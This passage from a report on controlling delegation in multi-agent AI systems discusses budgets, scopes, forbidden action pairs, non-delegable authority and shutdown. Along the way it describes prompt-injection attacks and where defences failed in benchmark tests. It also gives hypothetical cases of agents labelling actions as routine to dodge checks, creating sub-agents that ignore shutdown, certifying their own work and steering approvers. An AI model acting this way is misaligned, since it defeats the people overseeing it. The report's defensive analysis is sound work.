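A shared counter is harder to get right when sub-agents run at the same time. Suppose €100 remains and two sub-agents each try to spend €80. If both read the counter before either purchase reduces it, both purchases pass the check and the total exceeds the limit by €60. Khan reproduced this race without a lock on the counter, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which makes each request wait until the previous one finishes, they overspent in none. Khan also built a budget in the programming language Rust that the compiler won't let a program copy or spend twice,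 which protects against a programmer forgetting the lock.

Sub-agents also have to be able to reach the counter. A sub-agent that loses its connection can either stop buying or rely on an old copy of the balance, and two agents with old copies can both spend the last euro. Zhu and Wang prove that unallocated money cannot remain safely available to every disconnected group of agents. A sub-agent with its own share can keep working while disconnected, so a company might combine the remedies by giving each sub-agent a small share and using the counter for the rest.

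Both methods can fail when unused money goes back to the pool too early. In Zhu and Wang's example, a grant covers two paid actions, and workers A and B get one each. B uses its own. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling program assumes A has failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B spends that allowance as well. Then A's original request goes through, so the workers have taken three paid actions under a grant for two.

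Waiting longer doesn't fix this, because the program cannot distinguish a request that never ran from one whose reply is late. In Zhu and Wang's design, the money stays reserved until the payment service confirms either the result or that the request did not run and never will. This protects the limit, but some of the budget may go unspent if neither confirmation comes.

The price of an action can also be unknown until it is finished. A register extract has a fixed price, but the cost of a model call depends on how much text the model produces. *Agent Contracts* acknowledges that its monitor can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. In one of its 50 test runs with three agents, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units in which providers measure text) used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Khan's program instead reserves a worst-case amount before each call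 and afterwards returns whatever the call did not use. By default it reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it may refuse a call that the budget could have covered.

A simpler idea is to show the agents how much of their budget is left and trust them to stop. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested this on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier share a task. Each team could run 20 commands in total, and all teams used the same model.

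| Control | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 |
| Agents see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Shared counter refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas, 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Showing agents the count reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, which was still above the limit. Each control had only five runs of one task. The teams with quotas also scored higher on the task than those with the counter, but the counter runs included an extra check, so the quotas may not explain the gap.

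An earlier trial by Heng failed because the guard counted entries in the task's internal ledger but not shell commands, of which the teams ran between 22 and 67. A company that limits the finance assistant's register extracts would have the same problem if the assistant could buy them through a second service that the counter didn't cover.

### What a depth limit bounds

A limit on delegation depth restricts the length of a chain of grants, not the number of agents at each level. The thirteen-agent example needs a depth of two. At the same depth, a lead agent can create ten sub-agents that each create ten more, which puts 100 agents at the lowest level. Even with a depth limit of one, the lead agent can start a thousand sub-agents, all at once or one after another.

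A depth limit is still useful because an instruction can change at each hand-off, and a short chain leaves fewer grants to trace when something goes wrong. But to limit the number of agents, a company also has to cap how many sub-agents each agent may create over the whole task. With a cap of three and a depth of two, there can be at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents. A spending limit can also restrict the number of agents if it includes the cost of running them. If every agent costs at least €10 to run, €1,000 pays for no more than 100.

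### Scopes and budgets along a chain

*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, combines limits on depth, totals and combinations of actions. Software outside the language model keeps a record of each session, which begins when a user starts a task, and checks every proposed action against that record.

An agent's scope in this model has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session. A sub-agent's scope combines its parent's scope with one that the company has set for the sub-agent's role:

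S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ means the items that are in both sets, and ∪ means the items that are in at least one of them. The rule combines forbidden pairs with ∪ because a longer list of prohibitions leaves an agent less freedom. The table applies the rule to the order matcher, assuming the company now also lets the lead agent email suppliers.

| Part | Lead agent | Order matcher's role | Order matcher's scope |
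|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, purchase orders, delivery records | Purchase orders, delivery records, contracts | Purchase orders, delivery records |
| Action types | Read, write, send externally | Read, write | Read, write |
| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Internal, confidential, personal | Internal, confidential |
| Forbidden pairs | Read and send externally | Read and delete | Both pairs |

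The role would allow the order matcher to open contracts, but the lead agent cannot pass on access it lacks. Both forbidden pairs also apply to the order matcher, although it cannot send or delete anything.

Muruaga adds six budget ceilings:

- delegation depth
- cumulative blast radius, a measure of how much damage the session's actions could do
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
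- combinations of actions across domains
- computing cost

The infrastructure sets the ceilings when the session starts and tracks them. An agent cannot negotiate a higher ceiling, and each ceiling can only stay the same or fall along the delegation chain. None of the six ceilings limits the number of sub-agents.

The infrastructure scores each resource's blast radius between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard damage would be to reverse, and 20% how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88.

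### The proof that reachable damage cannot grow

The first of the two main theorems in *Bounded Agents* concerns the resources an agent could still affect. A resource r counts as reachable for agent p if it lies within p's scope and its score fits within what remains of p's blast-radius budget:

reachable(p) = {r in R(p) : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p)}

Under the theorem, everything reachable for a sub-agent is also reachable for its parent. The proof takes one hand-off at a time and has three steps:

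1. The rule for combining scopes leaves the sub-agent with no resources that its parent lacks.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and its record of used budget starts from its parent's and can only grow. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger.
3. A resource that fits within the smaller remaining budget also fits within the larger one. Since the sub-agent's resources also belong to its parent, the parent can reach everything that the sub-agent can.

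The same argument applies at each later hand-off in the chain. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can reach only what that sub-agent's position allows.

Suppose the lead agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.1. The remaining 0.9 is enough to reach a production database at 0.88. By default, Muruaga lowers the ceiling by 30% at each hand-off, so the sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7. The sub-agent also inherits the 0.1 already used, which leaves 0.6, enough for a shared team document but not for a customer's personal record.

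The second step depends on the inherited record. If the sub-agent had started from zero, it would have 0.7 left, and once the lead agent had used enough, the sub-agent could reach resources that the lead agent no longer could. Anything the lead agent uses later must therefore also count against sub-agents that are already running.

The theorem relates an agent only to the agents above it in its chain, so it does not cover siblings, which are sub-agents of the same parent. In the example, two siblings could each start with 0.6 left. If each has its own record, they can use 1.2 together, bringing the session total to 1.3. Each chain satisfies the theorem, but the total exceeds the ceiling of 1.0 for the same reason as in the €9,000 example.

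One count for the whole session would prevent this. Muruaga requires cumulative accounting along a chain but does not say whether siblings share a budget. The paper's 99 delegation tests all gave the expected result, but they too used chains, of two to eight hand-offs. A company adopting the model would itself have to add the shared count or divide the budget among siblings.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives each sub-agent its own action history and its own score for likely policy violations, but leaves open how much of that score should pass back to the parent. The answer depends on how an organization wants to assign responsibility among its agents.

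### Forbidden combinations

Two permitted actions can cause harm together without exceeding any budget. The finance assistant may need to read confidential supplier prices for one task and email a supplier for another. An agent that does both can send one supplier's prices to a competitor. A check that considers each action separately would allow both.

*Bounded Agents* limits combinations of actions with X, a list of combinations of action types that are forbidden within a session. The checking software records which action types have occurred in the session. If an agent has read something and an agent then proposes to send an external message, the software finds the pair "read and send externally" in X and blocks the message. The record covers every agent in the session, so the software also blocks an email proposed by the lead agent if the order matcher did the reading.

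The check does not track the data. If the pair covers all reading, the software refuses an external email even when the only file anyone has opened is a public price list. A company can define a separate action type for reading confidential files, but Muruaga assigns each tool to exactly one type, so the company would need one tool for reading confidential files and another for other files.

Some tasks also need both actions in a restricted pair. To chase a supplier about an incorrect invoice, the assistant has to read the invoice and write to someone outside the company. The intent declared at the start of a session can lift the restriction on a particular pair, but the restriction then offers no protection in that session. This leaves the problem that Tran-Truong and colleagues found with permitted public destinations.

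Restricting pairs of actions also doesn't prevent harm that takes three or more steps. For example, an agent might read a secret, write it into another document and then send that document internally to someone who shouldn't see it. Muruaga therefore also allows ordered sequences on the list. The software refuses the action that would complete a sequence, even if other actions came in between. A declared intent cannot lift these restrictions.

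The second main theorem covers forbidden pairs of action types. It assumes that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires both actions in at least one particular pair. If X, the set of forbidden pairs, contains such a pair for each of these outcomes, no series of actions that passes the checks can produce any of them. Producing one would require running both actions in a forbidden pair, but the software would refuse the second because the first would already be on the record.

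The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The list is complete. If X lacks the pair that makes an outcome possible, nothing in the theorem rules that outcome out.
2. The software checks actions one at a time. If it checks a read by one sub-agent and an external message by another simultaneously, neither action is on the record yet and both pass. This is the same race as with an unlocked spending counter.
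3. The list stays fixed during the session. Any exceptions for the user's declared intent must be in place before the session starts, where the model's output cannot change them.

Completeness is the hardest of these to establish. Muruaga's procedure starts from a list of outcomes to prevent and measures how many of them the restrictions cover. A score of 100% means the restrictions cover everything on that list, but the list may omit a harm nobody thought of. The lists in the tests were short, with three to nine pairs and up to eight ordered sequences per domain.

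### How the restrictions performed against attacks

Muruaga first tested the restrictions on two public benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which text from a tool instructs an agent to steal data or cause direct harm. Muruaga used 400 attack tools from Agent Security Bench, half stealthy and half disruptive. The software received the attacker's action and the session's history, without a model first deciding whether to follow the attacker, and either blocked the action or let it through.

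| Benchmark and attack type | Cases | Success with no restrictions | Success with complete list | Success with incomplete list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data stealing | 544 | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 510 | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy | 200 | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive | 200 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On InjecAgent, the incomplete list lacked only one pair, yet almost 40% of the data-stealing attacks succeeded. Both figures fit the theorem, but they provide little evidence about how complete a list would be if a company wrote it without knowing which attacks to expect.

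Most direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the complete list of combinations because they needed only one action within the agent's scope. For example, such a list cannot stop a single harmful payment by an agent that is allowed to make payments. Stopping that payment requires a separate check of its details, such as the recipient and the amount.

The stealthy attacks that succeeded on Agent Security Bench all used two data-export tools, which the test had classified as writing data rather than sending it externally. Muruaga notes that an existing rule against combining two types of action would have blocked both tools if they had been classified correctly. A company could make the same mistake with a tool whose name doesn't reveal that it sends data externally.

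The third test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a live model works through office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga simulated a model under an attacker's control by inserting the benchmark's own attack call after the model's first legitimate tool call, so the model's ability to resist attacks gave no protection. The test covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack.

| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
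|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The check for forbidden combinations produced most of the improvement in the first row, although other checks also contributed in the office domain. The improvement in the other two rows came mainly from intent binding, a separate check of whether an action matches the resources and action types declared for the task.

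Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the checks. In four, an agent deleted a file after reading, a pair of actions missing from the list. In the other fourteen, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. Two of these changed a scheduled payment. The finance assistant has a similar weakness, because replacing a supplier's bank details in a draft batch looks like the batch drafter's ordinary editing.

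Other controls have produced results similar to those from forbidding combinations. Muruaga also ran Progent, which applies rules to individual tool calls, and it allowed no successful attacks in the AgentDojo domains available for comparison. In a simplified simulation on InjecAgent, a control that tracks the sensitivity of data allowed 1.7% of the data-stealing attacks. The list of forbidden combinations has not outperformed every alternative, so the case for it is that it is simple and comes with a proof under stated conditions.

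Muruaga also designed 23 attacks with full knowledge of the system. The only prohibited outcome the system failed to prevent involved work split across sessions, a gap the paper acknowledges. The record of past actions covers a single session, so the system does not connect a confidential file an agent reads in one session with a message it sends in another. The finance assistant runs every week, so this gap matters in practice even without an attacker.

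Closing the gap requires a record that outlasts the session, which Muruaga leaves to future work. Keeping the current record forever would be impractical, because after the first confidential file no agent could ever email a supplier again. A longer record would need to track which information an agent still has, or expire after a period the company considers safe. Budgets that reset with each session also need a lasting record. If the €1,000 for supplier checks is meant to last a month, the counter must carry over between weekly sessions.

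## Which authority should not be delegated

People use "non-delegable" in three senses, and each needs a different control. The word can describe authority reserved for a person or authority reserved for the lead agent. It can also describe a duty, where others may do the work but the original party still answers for the result.

| Meaning | Finance example | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may hold the authority | Approving a payment batch | Prepare the batch and point out problems |
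| The lead agent may not pass the authority on | Submitting an approved batch to the bank | Only the lead agent may submit it |
| The duty to answer stays | Paying suppliers correctly | Do all the checking, while the company answers for errors |

A reference monitor can block approvals from agents or payments from sub-agents, but it cannot hold anyone accountable for a mistake. If a manager writes in the company's rules that supplier payments are non-delegable, they may mean only that the company will take responsibility for errors. Under that reading, every sub-agent could still make payments.

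Participants in the study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also made separate judgments about how much work an AI should do and who should make consequential decisions. Someone could therefore want the assistant to check every invoice but refuse to let it approve any.

### A delegate may not delegate

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, starts from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), the English Court of Appeal based the rule on the confidence a principal places in the particular agent she chooses. The agent therefore needs her permission, either express or implied by the circumstances, to appoint a substitute.

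Under section 2349 of California's Civil Code, unless the principal forbids it, an agent may delegate an act only if the act is purely mechanical, only the sub-agent can lawfully perform it, local custom allows agents to delegate it, or the principal has specially authorized its delegation. India's Contract Act of 1872 has a similar rule. An agent who breaks it is responsible for the substitute's acts, and those acts do not bind the principal.

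Confidence in a particular person is a weak reason for treating software agents differently. The lead agent and its sub-agents may all run on the same model, so the batch drafter may be as skilled as the lead agent. They differ in their instructions and in what they have read. The invoice reader processes text written by outsiders, which may contain a prompt injection. If only the lead agent can submit payments, the agent with payment authority doesn't read that text directly, and the company has only one agent's payments to check. An injection could still reach the lead agent through the sub-agents' reports.

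California's exception for mechanical acts does not carry over well to AI agents. Submitting an approved batch of payments is mechanical, yet a mistake can send money to a thief. The Indian rule on unauthorized substitutes relies on a court to decide afterwards whose acts bind the principal. But a bank's computer acts on any instruction with valid credentials, so the company has to stop an unauthorized sub-agent before it can make a payment.

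### Duties that stay with the company

The leading British case on non-delegable duties in tort, the law of civil wrongs, is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty extended to the contractor's work, so the authority would be liable for any negligence by the people running the lesson, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully.

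Lord Sumption reasoned that the pupil was in the authority's care, was especially vulnerable, and had no control over how the authority chose to perform its duty. None of this depends on who does the work, so the same reasoning applies if software replaces the contractor. But it doesn't cover every relationship. A supplier, for example, is not in the care of the company it supplies, and the company's obligation to pay comes from their contract. Even so, the practical result is similar, since a company that pays the wrong account usually still owes the supplier.

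Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that responsibility attaches to people by default. An employer can question or sanction a colleague who signs off a change, and that colleague also has professional and legal duties. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organization assigns that responsibility. For the finance assistant, this means naming the person responsible for the weekly run before it starts.

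### Matters for boards and officials

In 1992 the Cadbury Committee, which drew up Britain's first corporate governance code, recommended that every board keep a formal schedule of decisions reserved to it. The schedule was meant to keep the direction and control of the company firmly in the board's hands. The committee expected it to cover major purchases and disposals, capital projects, risk policies, and limits on how much each manager may approve.

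Section 141(c)(2) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a board give a committee most of its powers, but not the power to adopt, amend or repeal bylaws. The statute gives no reason for this exception, but a good one is that bylaws can define who holds which power, so a committee that could change them might expand its own role. The same reason applies equally to software agents, because limits on an agent's authority don't constrain it if it can rewrite them.

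US procurement policy bars contractors from performing inherently governmental functions. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) defines these as functions so intimately related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Examples include binding the government by contract and controlling the disbursement of federal funds. Gathering information, giving advice, and doing routine internal work such as running the mail room do not normally count.

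For work that is not on the official list of examples, the policy gives two tests, and meeting either is enough:

- **Nature of the function.** The work exercises a sovereign power, as when an official arrests someone or sentences them to prison.
- **Discretion.** The work commits the government to one of several possible courses, and existing rules do not already set the acceptable range and provide for oversight.

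The aim is for government action to result from informed, independent judgments by officials who are accountable to the President and bound by law. A company has no sovereign powers, but the discretion test suits the finance assistant. The user exercises discretion when she decides whether to pay a batch, hold it or query it. Submitting the batch afterwards involves almost none, so the lead agent can do it. If the company has a rule to pay any invoice under €500 that exactly matches an order and a delivery, approving such an invoice requires little judgment, and she might not need to do it herself.

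Whether a reserved decision should stay reserved as models improve depends on the reason for reserving it. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people will ever choose to let agents make moral decisions, because current agents are very bad at them. That reason would weaken if agents got better. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that government decisions must stay with people "regardless of technical capability" if they determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require contextual moral judgment. For these decisions, it argues, legitimacy requires a person who is present in the act of deciding and accountable for it.

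Paying invoices raises few questions of legitimacy in this sense. When a finance department reserves a decision, the reason will usually be the risk of error and the difficulty of repairing it, so the company can revise its list of reserved decisions as it gains experience.

### Acts that are hard to undo

Logs, audits and revocation help after something has gone wrong, but if an act cannot be undone, only a check beforehand can prevent the loss. This is the main argument for reserving irreversible or very damaging acts.

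Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, a personal contribution to a European Commission forum, proposes judging actions by four properties:

- whether anyone can undo the action
- how much it affects the user's interests
- whether it expresses something essential about who the user is
- whether there is time for a person to review it

Valente's "non-delegable core" contains actions that are fully irreversible and closely tied to the user's identity. Neither the user's consent nor the system's ability would make it acceptable for the system to take these actions autonomously. Examples include legal filings, high-stakes public statements and irrevocable financial commitments above a threshold that the user sets. The last example fits the rule poorly, because a user who sets the threshold at €10 million has in effect consented to almost everything below it. Routine purchases such as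 printer paper also aren't closely tied to the user's identity, so for the finance assistant the useful properties are reversibility and size.

Both depend on the safeguards around the action. Deleting a folder does much less harm if there is a backup. A payment that waits overnight before the bank releases it is easier to stop than an instant transfer. A company can therefore sometimes take an action out of the core by making it reversible, which may take less work than having a person approve it every time. Dykstra applies this idea to a cyber-defense agent that may contain a threat temporarily but needs an operator's confirmation before it changes policy permanently. Similarly, the finance assistant could be allowed to put a suspicious invoice on hold but not to delete the supplier's record.

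An approval threshold based on payment size has to apply to the total for each supplier or each run, like any other spending limit. Otherwise an agent could split a large payment into several small ones that need no approval.

An agent's good performance on similar tasks is not enough to justify delegating a damaging act to it. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) discusses a billing agent that, at the highest of three levels of autonomy, may send customers approved replies and close routine invoice-status cases. It may not waive charges, alter terms or make legal representations, even though all of these can come up in the same conversation. Holmström argues that AI ability is so uneven across similar-looking tasks that success at one step is weak evidence for the next. The company should therefore treat each increase in autonomy as a new authorization decision, supported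 by evidence from that workflow.

### Authority over authority

Some powers determine what other powers an agent has. They include issuing a root grant, widening a grant, approving an exception, changing the rules on what needs approval, and switching off the logs. Although changing a setting moves no money itself, an agent that can add "pay without approval" to its own grant can make the payment a moment later, and the monitor will correctly allow it because the grant now permits it.

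Issuing a narrower grant to a sub-agent does not belong on this list, because the grant stays within what the user has already authorized. Valente disagrees, arguing in a reply to a reader's comment that creating a sub-agent belongs in the non-delegable core and needs a person's approval every time. He reasons that the new agent inherits the scope of the user's authority but not the user's intentions, so its possible effects are unbounded.

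That describes full delegation, but not an invoice reader that can only open one folder and write to an internal workspace. Valente's rule would also require the user to approve all three sub-agents every week, before any of them had done anything for her to judge. A company could instead approve the permitted kinds and number of sub-agents in the root grant and require separate approval only for exceptions.

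Dykstra argues that the agent must not decide, while it is working, what goes on the list of reserved powers. Deciding which actions are reversible, which need review and which are non-delegable is itself a security decision. Accountable people must therefore make it in advance, record it as policy for the agent to work within, and revisit it when conditions change.

An agent that classifies its own actions can avoid a check by labelling an action as routine. Outsiders can also influence that classification through prompt injection. For example, a supplier's invoice might describe new bank details as a "minor correction that needs no approval". If the policy requires approval for every change of bank details, the change still needs approval however the invoice describes it.

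Dykstra applies the same separation to evidence. An agent that proposes a change should not also control the approval policy, the logging configuration or the tests by which others judge the change, because it would then be certifying its own work. If the finance assistant controlled the logs, the company would also struggle to meet its duty to answer for errors, since nobody could reconstruct what had happened.

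The argument establishes who should write the policy but not what it should contain. Dykstra lists which decisions must remain non-delegable as an unsolved problem. AI companies face this problem too. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic is considering human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take on more of its AI research, but has not yet named those decisions. The paper recommends a transparency standard that would reveal both whether companies reserve consequential decisions for people and every case in which an agent made one anyway.

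### Stopping the sub-agents as well

The power to stop and correct a system protects against mistakes in all the other rules. If the company has drawn the core badly, someone can still halt the run and fix it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and ask for a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, with five properties:

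1. The agent has reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It has reason to create sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by these five properties. The fourth extends shutdown to agents further down the delegation chain. Without it, the user could stop the lead agent while the batch drafter kept working, because the lead agent would have passed on authority without the user's control over it.

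Soares and colleagues show that one natural design fails on exactly this point. The design, called utility indifference, tries to make the agent neutral about the button. Let U_N be the score for the agent's normal goal and U_S a score that rewards proper shutdown. The agent first takes an action a, which may include creating sub-agents, and then learns whether someone has pressed the button. Its total score is

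U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if someone does

The correction f(a) makes the two cases equally valuable on average:

f(a) = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if someone presses)

The agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press just to move from one case to the other. However, the correction also compensates the agent for damage to the shutdown system. Suppose the lead agent can create either sub-agents that stop on command or sub-agents that ignore the command but are slightly faster to set up. The scores below are invented.

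| Choice | Expected U_N, no press | Expected U_S, press | Correction f(a) | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents that stop | 99 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| Sub-agents that do not stop | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the sub-agents that do not stop, because they score one point more whether or not anyone presses the button. The 50 points of damage to the shutdown system do not affect the total. Neither would 5,000, because the correction would fall by the same amount that U_S rose. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not give up even the smallest amount of its normal goal to keep its sub-agents stoppable.

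Soares and colleagues consider penalties for creating unstoppable agents generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still benefits from avoiding correction has a reason to look for loopholes in the penalty's wording. Requiring an agent to preserve shutdown above everything else does not work either, since the agent might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. How much of its normal goal an agent should give up to preserve shutdown remained an open question.

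The theorem concerns an idealized agent that maximizes one particular formula, unlike an invoice assistant that a company builds from a language model. But a developer can make the same trade, because someone whose only target is the number of invoices processed has little reason to spend a week making sub-agents stoppable. The company can still require that work. If the software that starts the sub-agents can also stop them, the company doesn't have to rely on the lead agent's preferences.

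A stop rule also has to define what stopping means. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent constructing a building, which might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery as soon as the command arrived. A finance assistant that halts halfway through a submission could leave some suppliers paid and others not, with no clear record of which. A sensible rule would let the assistant finish or cancel the current bank instruction but start nothing new.

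Many parties can safely hold the power to stop a run, unlike payment authority. If the order matcher halts the assistant because the records look wrong, the usual result is a delay. The powers that should not be delegated are disabling the stop control, restarting a halted run and creating agents that the control cannot reach.

### When the approver cannot judge the proposal

A person can hold the right to decide while someone else in effect makes the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who signs whatever an expert recommends has only formal authority.

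Their model shows how this happens without any deception. A principal learns enough to judge the options herself with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she chooses. If only the agent is informed, she accepts its recommendation, because the agent's interests overlap with hers and a blind choice could be much worse. The agent therefore determines the outcome with probability

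(1 − E) × e

Suppose the finance assistant has a well-founded recommendation 90% of the time. If the user understands a batch well enough to judge it in 60% of cases, the assistant determines 36% of the outcomes (90% of the remaining 40%). If she is busy and can judge only 10% of cases, the assistant determines 81%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

The model also explains why a sensible person checks less as an agent improves. If her best option is worth B to her, and α is the probability that the agent's favourite option is also hers, the marginal benefit of her becoming informed is (1 − αe)B. With e at 0.9, this benefit falls from 0.55B to 0.145B as α rises from 0.5 to 0.95. As the benefit shrinks, she checks less and eventually approves batches on trust.

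Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the extreme case of a hypothetical superintelligent system with authority over people. Legislatures can delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the authority back. Rost argues that a radical gap in ability threatens all three abilities, since the agent would understand its principal far better than the principal understood the agent. Separate safeguards would then weaken together because each depends on the same human capacity for oversight. The finance department's problem is more often a shortage of time, but its safeguards share this dependence. If the user cannot follow the batch, she probably cannot use the logs to challenge it either.

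An approver who cannot judge what they are approving may be worse than no approver. Dykstra uses "liability sink" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a system they cannot understand or challenge. The user would take the blame for a false payment because she clicked a button under a summary the assistant wrote. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports a trial in which each person's agent had secretly been assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. It suggests that companies reveal how their approvers form their own judgment.

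The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's rules already address this difficulty with human contractors. A contractor may develop options, but may not do work so extensive or so close to the final product that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. Agencies need enough trained staff to evaluate the work independently. If time pressure or other conditions make independent evaluation impossible, keeping control may require government employees to do the work themselves.

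A company could apply the rule by changing what it asks the approver. She can't re-check forty invoices in ten minutes, but she can answer a narrower question, such as whether the company ordered €30,000 of steel from a supplier it has never used. Ordinary software can show her every changed bank account from the supplier records rather than from the assistant's summary. This raises E for the facts that matter most, even if she never understands how the assistant matched each delivery.

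She can also rely partly on the assistant's track record. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can accept an authority without following its reasoning if they can assess how well it has performed. A track record works for weekly invoices, where errors eventually come to light, but works badly for rare and irreversible acts, which provide few earlier cases to judge from and are most likely to be in the core.

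An approver's formal authority has some value even when she knows little. She can refuse a batch that looks odd or ask for more time, and an attacker has to get past her as well as the software. But if she can neither judge a class of actions nor obtain independent evidence about it, approval is the wrong safeguard. The company should instead make those actions reversible, limit their size, or not assign them to the assistant.

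### When a large core makes approval routine

A company worried about mistakes may reserve almost every decision for its users. According to Valente, users will then likely face so many requests that they approve them without reading, so requiring more confirmations produces less real oversight. How people handle such requests in practice is a separate empirical question, but a user asked to approve forty invoices in ten minutes has only fifteen seconds for each.

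*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) replies that people do not have to approve every action. Institutions already delegate by approving rules, and an agent can do the same kind of work within a "delegation envelope". The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. An action is inside the envelope if it passes four tests, which concern its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules.

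Software often cannot be certain that an action passes, because it has to interpret ordinary language or rely on a model's judgment. In that case, the agent may act only if

probability that the action passes all four tests ≥ α(R)

Here R measures how serious the action is, and the required probability α never falls as R rises. The company might require 90% for labelling an invoice and 99.9% for putting it in the draft batch.

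A confidence threshold works well for ordinary actions but should not decide what happens to reserved ones. If the threshold is anything below certainty, a sufficiently confident model could pay without approval, and a planted instruction might have raised its confidence. A batch of payments should count as approved only if the user has approved it, however likely she is to do so.

Approving rules can also weaken a person's oversight over time. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warns that people who delegate repeatedly may lose the practice they need to supervise and judge. Holmström likewise describes people who stay formally accountable while becoming less engaged. An employee who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years will be slower to notice a false one. The company could have her check a few invoices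 herself each week, which takes time but keeps her able to use the authority it has reserved for her.

For the finance assistant, the core could be quite short:

| Reserved authority | Holder | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a payment batch | User | Payments are hard to recover |
| Submit an approved batch | Lead agent | Keeps payment away from agents that read outside text |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Finance employee | One change can redirect every later payment |
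| Issue or widen a root grant | Finance manager | Determines what every agent may do |
| Change the core or the log settings | Administrator | Could remove every other limit |
| Disable the stop control or restart a halted run | Administrator | Could remove the last means of correction |

In a normal week, the user would make one decision about the batch, and the other human holders might have nothing to do. The entry for bank details is easy to overlook because changing them looks like clerical work. If an agent could change them, the user might approve the right supplier, invoice and amount and still send the money to a thief.

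## Keeping reserved authority from being passed on

A company's policy can forbid the lead agent from passing on its payment authority, but the policy alone does not stop the agent from doing so. The most reliable safeguard, listed first in the table, is to give no agent that authority. The other rows apply when an agent has to hold the authority, and are ordered from the weakest safeguard to the strongest.

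| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No agent's grant contains the authority | Agents using the authority or passing it on | The person who holds it acts on an agent's bad advice |
| Delegation depth of zero | The holder creating a child grant | The holder gives another agent a copy of its credential |
| Grant tied to one holder's identity | Another agent using the copy | The holder uses the authority because another agent asked |
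| Approval for each act | The holder acting without a person's consent | The person approves a harmful act |
| Approval by several people | One careless or dishonest approver letting an act through | All the approvers rely on the same false information |

### From an empty grant to several approvers

Leaving an authority out of every grant works because of attenuation. If the lead agent's grant does not include approving payment batches, no grant below it can include that either. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper, says that one way to prevent an agent's mistake would have been for the user to refuse to delegate purchasing authority.

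The company could treat submission to the bank the same way. A small program without a language model, rather than the lead agent, could send each batch once the user has approved it. A prompt injection cannot make such a program pay, because the program does not interpret text. The company also has to keep the bank's password away from the agents. If the password is in a folder they can read, an agent can pay even though no grant permits it.

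If the lead agent has to submit payments itself, the company can give it a grant with a delegation depth of zero. In DelegateGuard, the reference monitor described earlier, depth applies to a whole grant, so setting the lead agent's only grant to zero would also stop it from letting the invoice reader open invoices. The lead agent therefore needs two grants, one with a depth of one for reading and drafting, and one with a depth of zero for submitting approved batches.

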